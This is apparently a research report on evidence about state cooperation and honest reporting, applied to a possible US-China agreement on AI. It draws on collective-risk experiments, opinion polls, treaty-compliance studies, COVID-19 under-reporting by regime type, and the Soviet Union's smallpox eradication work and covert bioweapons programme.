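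Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal ones did. This is weak evidence that inequality makes groups less likely to succeed, because chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in six. The rich players' behavior is more informative. In the first round in which they could choose, they paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed, and the poor players did not make up for rich players who contributed less.

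The three rich players could have reached the target on their own by each paying the maximum of €4 in all seven remaining rounds, which would have raised exactly €84. But each would then have kept only €12, compared with an average of €20 if everyone had stopped paying and taken the risk. Self-interest therefore gave the rich reason to pay only part of the €84. Each could pay up to €20 without expecting to lose by it, which would leave €8 for each poor player to pay. Successful groups ended up close to this division.

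The players also disagreed about what was fair. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players but only 62 per cent of the rich ones said that the rich should contribute more. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, an experiment with starting sums from €20 to €60, also found that inequality led to an unfair division of effort. Wealth is only a rough stand-in for state capacity, because Tavoni's rich players had more money but could not contribute faster or make anyone else pay.

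Tavoni and colleagues also let some groups announce twice what they intended to pay. These pledges were not binding, yet seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups now succeeded. The unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 for the last three rounds and paid €31.80. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication also helped culturally mixed groups, although it did not sway determined free riders. Communication can evidently help a lot when most players want to reach the target and mainly need to know that the others do too.

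### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

In these games, everyone knew how much the group had to contribute to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. An equal share of 15 chips cost €6, so every group could afford the target.

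In other versions, the loss could range from €10 to €20, the threshold could range from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain values after the students had paid. The students could afford even 200 chips, since 20 chips cost exactly €11. Before paying, they proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average group pledge | Average group contribution | Groups that escaped the loss |
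|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when groups were uncertain about the threshold, but not when they were uncertain only about the size of the loss. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20 per cent chance, and none of them avoided it.

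The reason is that, when the threshold is uncertain, another chip costs a student more than she gains from it. Suppose a group has bought more than 100 chips and she is considering another at €1. It would raise the chance of escape by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to her, and return the usual 5 cents. She would pay €1 for a benefit of 20 cents, although the chip is worth €2 to the ten students together. When everyone knows the threshold, by contrast, the last chip needed costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore changes the game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

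Uncertainty about the threshold also made students less likely to keep their pledges. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged. The students came from the same university and had the same money to spend, so the difference came from their incentives. This is a reason not to treat trustworthiness as a fixed trait of a person or a state.

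Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, later found that cooperation survives a little uncertainty about the threshold but breaks down when there is too much. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, it should break down when the possible thresholds span about 16 chips. One more chip then raises the chance of avoiding the loss by about 6 percentage points, just enough to cover what the player paid for it. Narrowing the uncertainty through better science could therefore have little effect on cooperation for years and then a large one. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which even an uncertain threshold was better for cooperation than none.

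Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell their students that the game was about climate change, and they suggest that the results apply equally to space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing. Advanced AI looks like another hard case, because nobody knows at what level of capability, if any, people would lose control of it. Two governments could sincerely agree that they must not reach that level, and each could still decide that a slightly more capable system was worth building.

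The games leave out much of what governments face. The players were mostly students with a few dozen euros at stake, and none had to answer to generals or voters. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they could also make beating a rival more tempting, and these games offered no prize for that. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) came a little closer to politics by letting players elect representatives to decide for them. The voters favoured representatives who pressed others into cooperating while keeping a larger share of the gains for their own side.

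### Do citizens want to match what other countries do?

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, examined whether citizens would support threatening to stop cooperating if others stopped, the threat that sustains cooperation in repeated games. In a 2009 poll of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79 per cent wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 96 per cent of Chinese respondents and 73 per cent of Americans wanted their country to act whether or not other countries reached an agreement. Two per cent of the Chinese and 12 per cent of the Americans wanted to act only if others did.

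The Chinese figure probably overstates unconditional support. The World Bank asked whether the respondent's country "would have a responsibility" to act, which encourages respondents to say yes. Tingley and Tomz reply that the 2009 poll used neutral wording and got similar answers, but that poll did not include China.

They also asked 708 American adults how much fossil fuel the United States should use in five situations, ranging from large increases by other countries to large cuts. They scored the answers from −100 for a large American increase to 100 for a large American cut. The average was 53 if other countries stayed as they were, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall when other countries used more fossil fuel. About 55 per cent of the respondents gave the same answer in every situation, and 23 per cent consistently followed what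 other countries did. The sample leaned Democratic, but the pattern held among Republicans too.

Leading by example may work better than threatening to pollute more in retaliation, since that threat is hard to believe if voters would oppose carrying it out. Tingley and Tomz found more support for punishing polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions and public shaming, especially when the polluter was violating a treaty. Experiments in ten major emitting countries also suggest that leading by example can help. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports that a government's pledge increased public support for ambitious policies abroad only if the pledge was unconditional.

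Public attitudes may be less generous when restraint could give a rival an advantage. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Threat and Opportunity*, asked 2,506 Chinese adults how Beijing should respond to American restrictions on visas for Chinese students and workers. The largest group, 40 per cent, wanted to restrict Americans in return, while 28 per cent wanted to attract more of them. In the climate survey, by contrast, 2 per cent wanted to make climate action depend on other countries. The two surveys differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that people can favour acting alone against a common danger and still want to retaliate in a dispute between two countries. An agreement on AI would involve both a common danger and a dispute between countries.

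### What Americans and Chinese tell pollsters about AI

Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many would risk that lead for stricter rules. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent called US leadership extremely or very important and 22 per cent called it not too or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a "resounding yes" on whether AI is a competition the country must win. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. These findings are compatible because Pew asked whether leadership mattered, while Change Research asked voters to weigh it against stricter rules. Voters would have to give up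 less under an agreement with China than in Change Research's question, since the agreement would restrain China too.

Support for cooperation in general is weak evidence of support for cooperation with China. Gallup found majority support for multilateral cooperation in developing AI, which could mean working only with allies. Zhou (2026) reported in China Daily that 59 per cent of respondents to a 2025 poll for the Committee of 100, a civic group, wanted the United States to work more closely with China on diplomatic matters, but the question was not about AI.

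In an older GovAI survey, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans weakly agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. They also weakly agreed that the country should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse, so the survey could be cited in support of either policy.

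Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities. About 61 per cent disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26 per cent agreed. But only 35 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43 per cent opposed it. Only 17 per cent thought that AI could threaten the human race. Many of these students apparently thought cooperation was needed but did not see a danger that would justify much sacrifice.

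Two American polls that Corvino and Li cite for comparison show more support for shared limits than for helping a rival. In 2023, 59 per cent of voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, but 71 per cent of adults disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China.

The wider Chinese public seems to worry more about rivalry with the United States than about runaway AI. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a Tsinghua University survey, covered 2,000 adults. About 60 per cent rated strategic competition with the United States as a high or relatively high threat to China, while about 30 per cent said the same of uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI. Some 79 per cent thought the United States was trying to contain China. People with these priorities may care a good deal about what an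 AI agreement would give the other side.

Many Chinese respondents are still open to cooperation with the United States. Zeller and colleagues found that 73 per cent saw the United States as a threat to China's security, but 68 per cent saw a common interest in technological innovation. That interest could be in buying chips rather than preventing accidents. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, found that only 17 per cent regarded the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment.

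It is hard to know how candid such answers are. Corvino and Li's students gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, and their support for cooperation matched their government's stated position, so a sincere student and a cautious one might have given the same answer. Even an accurate poll would be a poor guide to how the Chinese government will act, because Chinese leaders do not need a majority of voters to stay in power. American voters have more influence over their leaders, but a president can still refuse an agreement that most voters would accept.

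## Cross-country data on treaty compliance and honest reporting

Political scientists have compared treaty compliance and official statistics, which outsiders can sometimes check, across many countries to find out which kinds of state keep their treaties and which report honestly. Unlike laboratory experimenters, they can seldom rule out that a state broke a treaty because it was unable to comply.

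### Why do states break agreements?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their treaty commitments, and that most breaches are not deliberate cheating. States help draft treaties and can refuse to sign them, so the treaties they join normally serve their interests. Once a state has signed, its ministries find it easier to follow the rules than to decide each time whether to break them, and officials feel some obligation to obey.

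Chayes and Chayes traced most breaches to vague treaty wording, shortages of money, staff or expertise, and the time it takes to change how a society behaves. For example, a government may sincerely promise to halve factory pollution but have only twelve inspectors for 5,000 factories. Scholars call this view the managerial school because its members treat breaches as problems to manage with clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help. Its members have little faith in sanctions, which governments seldom impose and which also hurt the country imposing them.

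If the managerial school is right, a state's capacity is very good evidence of how it will behave after it signs a treaty. A state with a strong bureaucracy would lack the most common reason for breaking a treaty, so it should keep nearly all its commitments.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but thought many treaties required very little. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. Suppose a country is already closing old power stations, so its emissions will fall from 100 to 85 with or without a treaty. A treaty that caps emissions at 90 has no depth, and the country will comply perfectly. A treaty that caps them at 60 has a depth of 25.

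A treaty can therefore have a high compliance rate and involve very little cooperation. If 95 per cent of states comply with a treaty that asks each for a real cut of 2 units, and the rest cut nothing, the average cut is 1.9 units. If only 60 per cent comply with a treaty that asks for 20 units, and the rest again cut nothing, the average cut is 12 units, about six times as much despite the lower compliance rate.

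Deeper agreements also give states more reason to cheat. If a state would gain 1 by cheating and has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, it will comply if the penalty exceeds 2. If a deeper treaty raises the gain to 5, the penalty must exceed 10. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that states will not cooperate deeply without a credible threat of punishment, and their view became known as the enforcement school. On this account, a capable state will break a demanding agreement whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

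The two schools are hard to test against each other. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so any estimate of the treaty's depth is partly a guess. States also choose which treaties to join, and a government that expects to break a demanding one may stay out and avoid a recorded violation.

### Powerful members and efficient bureaucracies in the European Union

Members of the European Union have less freedom to choose which rules they accept, because most EU laws bind even the governments that voted against them. Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, analyzed more than 6,300 violations of EU law and found that powerful members were the most likely to break it, while small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Administrative capacity also made a difference among powerful members. Britain and Italy had similar political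 power, but Britain had a far more efficient bureaucracy and complied much better.

Both schools are therefore partly right. The managerial school can explain why Britain did better than Italy, and the enforcement school can explain why powerful members, who have less to fear from the others, broke the rules most. A "strong" state can mean one that governs efficiently or one that can resist pressure from abroad. The EU study suggests that efficiency makes a state more likely to comply and that power makes it less likely to. China and the United States have plenty of both, so the study gives no clear prediction about either.

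*Why Noncompliance* (Börzel 2021) describes how a large EU member state can bargain over a breach. In November 2018 the European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened proceedings against Italy over its planned budget, with possible fines of up to 0.2 per cent of national income. After months of argument, Italy settled for a deficit of 2.04 per cent of national income instead of the 2.4 per cent it had wanted. The threat of enforcement had some effect, but the final figure was a compromise.

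Efficient states can also be uncooperative when a rule is burdensome enough. Börzel counts Britain and the Netherlands among the EU members with the best overall compliance records, but says they were as reluctant as Spain, Italy and Greece to follow EU law on asylum and refugees. Few people would attribute this reluctance to a shortage of competent Dutch or British officials. Britain left the EU in 2020, so its good compliance record was a poor guide to whether it would keep accepting the rules.

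According to Börzel, a member state accused of breaking EU law usually argues that the law does not apply to the case or disputes what it requires. This fits the managerial school's point about vague wording, but a government that was cheating would probably make the same arguments.

The figures on violations also have problems. In 2000 Börzel found that the totals in the Commission's annual reports did not match the individual cases listed in the annexes. An official attributed the mismatch to reporting methods, and she was satisfied that there was no political motive. But when she said she would publish her own count, he objected that it would damage the credibility of the Commission's figures, and his superior offered her the Commission's internal data instead. Even an accurate count includes only the violations that the Commission discovered and chose to pursue, so any country it watches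 more closely will look worse.

The EU is also an unusually favourable setting for compliance. Its law takes precedence over national law, and an independent court can enforce it. No court could enforce an AI agreement against China or the United States, so power might matter more under such an agreement than in Europe. All the states in the study were democracies, so it does not show whether a capable authoritarian state would behave like Britain.

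### Do democracies cooperate more than authoritarian states?

In *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002), Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to conclude trade agreements. They argued that in a recession, voters may suspect the government of damaging the economy by protecting favoured industries, even when the real cause lies abroad. A trade agreement helps an honest leader because partner countries will complain publicly if he breaks it, so their silence gives voters some reason to believe he is not to blame. An autocrat gains less from this reassurance because voters cannot remove him.

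In this argument, democratic leaders sign trade agreements because the agreements make their conduct easier to check, which helps them stay in office. They need not be more benevolent than other leaders. But the study deals with which governments sign agreements, and a leader may sign without intending to sacrifice much. Cooperation is also easier on trade than on most global dangers, because a country can punish another that cheats without harming everyone else.

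*National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer, 2009) compared the climate policies of 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. Democracies made stronger political commitments, which include ratifying treaties and reporting on emissions. The effect of democracy on the level and trend of emissions was ambiguous.

Some democracies may have been happy to make promises only as long as they did not have to keep them, but emissions over so short a period are a poor measure of a government's sincerity. Emissions fell steeply in much of the former Soviet bloc in the 1990s because industry collapsed, not because of climate policy. The binding targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time, applied only from 2008. The study does show that commitments can far exceed results, and that anyone who judged states by the treaties they signed would have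 overestimated how much democracies were doing.

Authoritarian states also differ in how much they cooperate. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) argued that three features help a government to cooperate: someone can hold its leader to account, the leader cannot easily reverse policy alone, and outsiders can see how it makes decisions. Single-party regimes tend to have more of these features than regimes built around one person or run by the army. Mattes and Rodríguez found that single-party regimes did cooperate more.

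This finding is somewhat encouraging about China, a single-party state. A party with established procedures can restrain a leader who wants to abandon an agreement, even though voters cannot. But Xi Jinping has much more personal power than his recent predecessors had, so the average behaviour of single-party regimes may not predict his well. Routine diplomatic cooperation is also much easier than giving up a dangerous technology.

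Like most comparisons between countries, these studies cannot fully separate the effect of democracy from other differences. Democracies tend to be richer and trade more, and many have been allies for decades. Researchers can adjust for these differences statistically, but only as far as they can measure them. Even a perfect estimate of the average difference between democracies and other countries would not be enough to predict what a particular government will do.

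### Counting the pandemic's dead

Publishing an accurate death toll costs a government little money but may embarrass its leaders, so it is a useful test of honesty when outsiders have another way to find out the truth. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they could compare the official toll with excess deaths, the number of deaths beyond those expected from past trends. By November 2021, the official worldwide toll was a little over 5 million, while the estimate from excess deaths was close to 17 million.

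In their working paper *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, Knutsen and Kolvani (2022) examined this gap. They took The Economist's estimates of excess deaths up to September 2021 for as many as 175 countries, subtracted each country's official COVID-19 deaths, and treated the remainder as under-reporting. To compare political systems, they divided countries at the midpoint of an electoral democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. The table gives their averages, and the last two rows are calculated from the first two.

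| Deaths per 100,000 people | 81 more autocratic countries | 91 more democratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 39 | 116 |
| Estimated but not reported | 152 | 51 |
| Estimated total | 191 | 167 |
| Share reported | 20% | 69% |

Estimates of excess deaths suggest that the pandemic was slightly deadlier in autocracies than in democracies. In official statistics, it appears three times as deadly in democracies, but autocracies reported only about a fifth of their deaths. Individual countries varied enormously around these averages. Some reported more COVID-19 deaths than their estimated excess deaths, which can happen when lockdowns prevent deaths from influenza and traffic accidents.

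Some of the difference between the two groups could come from poverty, since a poor country may lack the tests and registrars to count its dead. Knutsen and Kolvani therefore controlled for national income, population size and density, life expectancy and the share of people over 65. With these controls, moving from the lowest possible democracy score to the highest was associated with about 150 fewer unreported deaths per 100,000 people, and moving from the lowest capacity score to the highest with about 190 fewer. Higher capacity was also associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths, but democracy had no clear overall relationship with the number who died.

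### Honest reporting needs both ability and willingness

Knutsen and Kolvani argue that an accurate death toll requires both the ability to register deaths and the willingness to publish the true number. They expect the ability to come from state capacity and the willingness to come from democracy, and they write that "if either the capacity or willingness is missing, underreporting is likely to follow".

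Their examples of the two kinds of failure are Peru and Russia. Peru at first counted only people who had tested positive, although it did not have enough tests for everyone it suspected of having the disease. When it later widened its definition, its official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764, close to the estimate from excess deaths. Russia's own figures for excess deaths implied a toll three times the official one by November 2020. Its statistics agency confirmed that COVID-19 had caused more than 81 per cent of the increase in deaths, but Russia left its official COVID-19 count unchanged.

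To test whether capacity and democracy work together, Knutsen and Kolvani added a term that multiplies them:

unreported deaths = a + b × democracy + c × capacity + d × (democracy × capacity) + other factors

An extra unit of capacity then changes unreported deaths by c + d × democracy. If d is negative, capacity does more to reduce under-reporting in a democracy than in an autocracy. The estimates show this pattern for both unreported and excess deaths, although in some versions of the model the result was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard.

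In the most autocratic countries, Knutsen and Kolvani could not distinguish the effect of state capacity on either outcome from zero. The effect became clear at a democracy score of about 0.35, roughly the level of Iraq or Pakistan, and China scores well below that. Democracy also did not clearly reduce under-reporting in the states with the least capacity, where a government that wants to publish an honest count may lack the people to produce one.

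This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a capable authoritarian state will be candid, but it does not prove that capacity makes no difference in such states. Few countries are both extremely autocratic and well administered, so the estimates for them are imprecise. The data also end more than a year before China lifted its strictest controls and the virus spread across the country.

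*Containment or bad detection?* (Belmonte and Magnani 2025) distinguishes a state's capacity to treat and prevent disease, which lowers the number of infections, from its capacity to gather information, which raises the number it reports. Belmonte and Magnani found a U-shaped relationship between capacity and reported infections, using data from Colombian municipalities and from different countries in the first months of the pandemic. A low official figure may therefore come from good hospitals or from a lack of tests. It is evidence of dishonesty only if researchers can also show that the state was able to find the cases it left out.

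### Problems with the measures

Knutsen and Kolvani's main measure of state capacity partly reflects how well officials behave. It comes from a survey that asks experts, "Are public officials rigorous and impartial in the performance of their duties?" An official who alters death certificates on a minister's orders is neither, so the measure may predict honest reporting partly because countries with honest officials score higher on it.

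They defend the measure by arguing that a state can carry out its policies only if officials follow rules instead of their own preferences. This is reasonable for many policies, but a government that wants false statistics needs obedient officials, who are not necessarily impartial.

Knutsen and Kolvani repeated their tests with Hanson and Sigman's index, which deliberately excludes the character of the regime. When they controlled for the same background factors, the results were fairly similar: moving from the lowest to the highest capacity was associated with about 205 fewer unreported deaths per 100,000. Without those controls, the relationship almost vanished and was no longer statistically significant. The link between capacity and honest reporting also lost significance when they used their original capacity measure with excess-death figures from another source.

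The estimate for democracy, by contrast, grew from about 154 fewer unreported deaths to about 216 fewer with a different capacity measure. One plausible explanation is that the original estimate for "impartial administration" included some of the honesty associated with democracy. This is not certain, because the two tests used slightly different sets of countries and capacity scores from different years. Still, the finding about democracy looks more robust than the one about capacity.

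The mortality figures may also be biased. Many countries did not publish enough data on deaths from all causes, so The Economist estimated their excess deaths with a statistical model. The model's 121 indicators included measures of liberal democracy and freedom of expression. If less free countries tended to have more excess deaths among those with data, the model would assign more deaths to autocracies that published nothing. A researcher who compared those estimates with official tolls would then find under-reporting that the model had partly created. Knutsen and Kolvani acknowledge this problem, but point out that political variables were a small share of the indicators and that the direction of any bias is unclear.

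The argument also has a gap that better data would not fill. Knutsen and Kolvani have no direct measure of what leaders wanted, so they measure democracy and infer willingness from it. Some democratic governments surely wanted to hide deaths, and some autocratic ones may have wanted an honest count but lacked the means.

### Do autocracies falsify their figures?

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, avoided much of the difficulty with modelled deaths by basing their main conclusions on 93 countries that had reported their total deaths. They used WHO data for March 2020 to December 2021. They also ran the tests on 158 countries, including those whose totals the WHO had to predict.

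Official and excess deaths can differ even when a government reports honestly. Patients with other diseases may die because hospitals are overcrowded, which widens the gap, while social distancing can nearly eliminate influenza, which narrows it. Neumayer and Plümper therefore accounted for infection and vaccination rates, population age, income, lockdown strictness, season and government effectiveness.

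In the 93 countries, the most autocratic states left out an average of 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million, that is about 6,350 deaths a month. The difference was roughly three-fifths as large in the wider group. Neumayer and Plümper suggest this is because the WHO used official COVID-19 deaths to help predict total deaths, so a country that falsified its official count would also have lowered the estimate that might have revealed the falsification.

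Their findings on capacity are less encouraging than Knutsen and Kolvani's. More effective governments had lower official tolls and fewer excess deaths, but in the 93 countries the gap between the two was not clearly smaller, so capacity was not clearly associated with more honest reporting. However, their measure of democracy includes aspects of the rule of law, which Knutsen and Kolvani avoided because it overlaps with capacity. Each study may therefore attribute some of the effect of democracy to capacity, or the reverse.

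Neumayer and Plümper say that Belarus clearly fabricated its COVID-19 figures. Belarus never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021. According to Knutsen and Kolvani, an analysis of hacked passport data put the country's excess deaths in the pandemic's first year at about 14 times the official toll. Neumayer and Plümper's method also marks Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia, among others, as likely to have manipulated their data, but they do not claim to have proved that any government other than Belarus intended to deceive.

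Other studies have similar findings. *Regime type and data manipulation*, a 2024 article, built three indicators of manipulated COVID-19 data for nearly all sovereign states and compared them with how democratic each state is. It advises researchers to look for alternatives to official health figures where opposition parties lack autonomy or elections are uncompetitive. A 2023 Cato Institute research brief compares regions within Russia, which removes many of the differences between countries. Regions where the ruling party had a strong majority in the legislature manipulated COVID-19 death figures more, and those with better institutions did so less.

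The Russian evidence also suggests that a national government may not control, or even know about, every false figure. Knutsen and Kolvani cite a former employee of the national statistics agency who claimed that a regional official drew a line by hand to flatten the curve. If local officials deceive their superiors, the central government may pass on false figures that it did not invent. Foreign governments then receive bad information, just as they would if the central government had invented the figures itself.

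*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that most studies in a small but growing literature favour the view that autocracies handled the pandemic better, because democracies find it harder to impose lockdowns and other limits on freedom. But Knutsen and Kolvani note that some of the studies that found worse results in democracies relied on government figures. Those studies cannot distinguish an autocracy that saved lives from one that hid deaths.

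### Why some governments tell the truth

Neumayer and Plümper think every government is tempted to make its record look better, because democratic leaders fear losing elections and autocrats fear protests or coups. They expect democracies to cheat less, mainly because a leader who lies is more likely to get caught when independent health agencies collect the data and journalists may expose false figures. They add that democratic leaders depend more on protecting the health of the general population.

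On this explanation, honest reporting depends less on leaders' honesty than on the chance that someone will catch them lying. This resembles Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff's account of trade, in which leaders benefit from having partners who would complain about a breach. It also gives some hope for agreements with authoritarian states, since foreign inspectors might partly replace the scrutiny that journalists and opposition parties provide in a democracy. We can't determine from the pandemic data whether inspectors would succeed, because an authoritarian government can refuse to let them in.

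Governments also keep information from international organisations. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker observe that many states were slow or unwilling to give the WHO critical information for fighting COVID-19, and that states have also been reluctant to share climate data. Other countries need this information to protect themselves, so withholding it is closer to a failure of cooperation than publishing a false death toll at home.

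Excess deaths are a useful check on official COVID-19 counts only while governments keep publishing total deaths. Turkey stopped publishing them. Neumayer and Plümper say they know of no other country that did, but Knutsen and Kolvani report that Belarus stopped in June 2020. Neumayer and Plümper suspect that other governments realised too late that researchers could use the totals to check the official count. In the next pandemic, a government that wants to hide its death toll may withhold both figures from the start. An accident in an AI laboratory might leave no second set of figures for checking the official account.

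## The Soviet Union: smallpox eradication, biological weapons and nuclear arms control

Comparing cases within the Soviet Union avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Over three decades, the same one-party government supplied most of the vaccine that ended smallpox, secretly broke a ban on biological weapons, and kept some nuclear agreements while violating another. Its capacity and form of government changed much less than its conduct did, so neither alone can explain why its conduct varied.

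### The campaign against smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, that the WHO eradicate the disease worldwide. The Soviet Union had not sent a delegation to the assembly before.

According to Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Zhdanov argued mainly from self-interest. The Soviet Union had eliminated its own smallpox by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year across its long borders with countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Growing air travel meant that even countries without such borders had to keep vaccinating. Zhdanov reasoned that one worldwide campaign would cost much less than running national vaccination programmes indefinitely. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*,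 add that Soviet negotiators were "brutally honest" about their failure to keep imported cases out.

Moscow could have left others to pay for a campaign, but it offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year, so self-interest does not fully explain the proposal. Manela links the offer to Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West and to rivalry with the United States. The WHO was then running a malaria campaign that Washington heavily funded and the Soviet Union had no role in. Soviet officials suspected, with some reason, that the United States was using it to gain influence in poor countries. A smallpox campaign would let Moscow take the lead and draw attention to a success that the regime already celebrated at home.

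The American delegation showed little enthusiasm. For several years the smallpox programme had an annual budget of $100,000 to $200,000, one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field. The United States changed its position in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging its reputation. President Lyndon Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show his commitment to international cooperation. His officials presented health aid to domestic audiences as a weapon against communism. Bhattacharya and Campani argue that progress between 1958 and 1967 kept governments interested and made the later, larger effort possible. They object to histories in which the campaign gathered strength only after the Americans joined.

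Manela reports that the Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of vaccine directly to countries with smallpox and 298 million through the WHO. That makes nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used, or about 80 million a year for two decades. The United States gave about 192 million doses, but it also paid $25 million directly into the programme, which cost $98 million in all, and was the WHO's largest donor. *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017) gives a similar figure for the Soviet contribution of more than 1.5 billion doses, used in 45 countries.

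Capacity mattered a great deal, since only the Soviet Union had the factories to make that much vaccine. The two superpowers also cooperated better on smallpox than their relations elsewhere would suggest. Soviet officials had wanted a Russian to lead the campaign and objected when the WHO appointed an American, Donald Henderson. But Dmitry Venediktov, a senior Soviet health official, later told Henderson that they had checked him out and would support him fully. Henderson resolved problems with the quality of Soviet vaccine quietly to avoid embarrassing his partners. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the work of analyzing samples.

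Manela thinks it helped that political leaders on both sides paid little attention once they had approved the programme. Health officials who agreed about the science could then do the work, and the WHO could take credit that neither superpower would have given the other. Eradication was also easy for rivals to cooperate on because it gave neither a military advantage. The donations are strong evidence that Moscow was willing to cooperate, but much weaker evidence that it was benevolent, since it had selfish reasons to make them.

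### A biological weapons programme behind a treaty

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site verification from the British draft. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

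At the end of 1971, months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a new organisation that claimed to make civilian pharmaceuticals. Most of the scientists and technicians did not know what their work was for. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how officials prepared a cover story, or "legend", for every secret activity. For example, the legend for work on a dangerous virus might be that the laboratory was developing a vaccine.

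The health ministry took part in both the eradication campaign and the weapons programme. Yefim Smirnov, the general who directed the weapons programme until 1985, was a former health minister. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, reported in his memoirs that Zhdanov also chaired the interagency council that guided the programme's research. Leitenberg blames a small group of senior academy scientists, among others, for keeping the programme going, but does not name Zhdanov. Works in Progress' *The story of Viktor Zhdanov* (2020), an admiring profile, does not mention the weapons. Domaradskij was in a position to know, but a memoir is not enough to settle the claim, and the contrast between the two programmes does not depend on it.

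*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes smallpox as perhaps the most powerful weapon the Soviet programme produced before its expansion. Soviet scientists were therefore preparing to spread the disease in wartime while Soviet factories were making vaccine to eradicate it. Eradication also made smallpox a more dangerous weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating after 1980. Moscow probably did not donate the vaccine for this reason, since the donations first made hundreds of millions of people immune.

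A smallpox outbreak in 1971 also showed how selective Soviet openness was. The disease infected ten people and killed three in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. The Soviet government concealed the outbreak from other countries while Henderson was relying on Soviet and American delegates to put pressure on countries that were making too little progress. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002) released a translation of the official Soviet report three decades later in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*. Alan Zelicoff, who analysed the outbreak for them, argued that a weapons test on an island had infected a woman on a passing research ship. Two public health experts, Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover, thought this possible but noted conflicting accounts of whether she had gone ashore, where she could have caught the disease from someone else.

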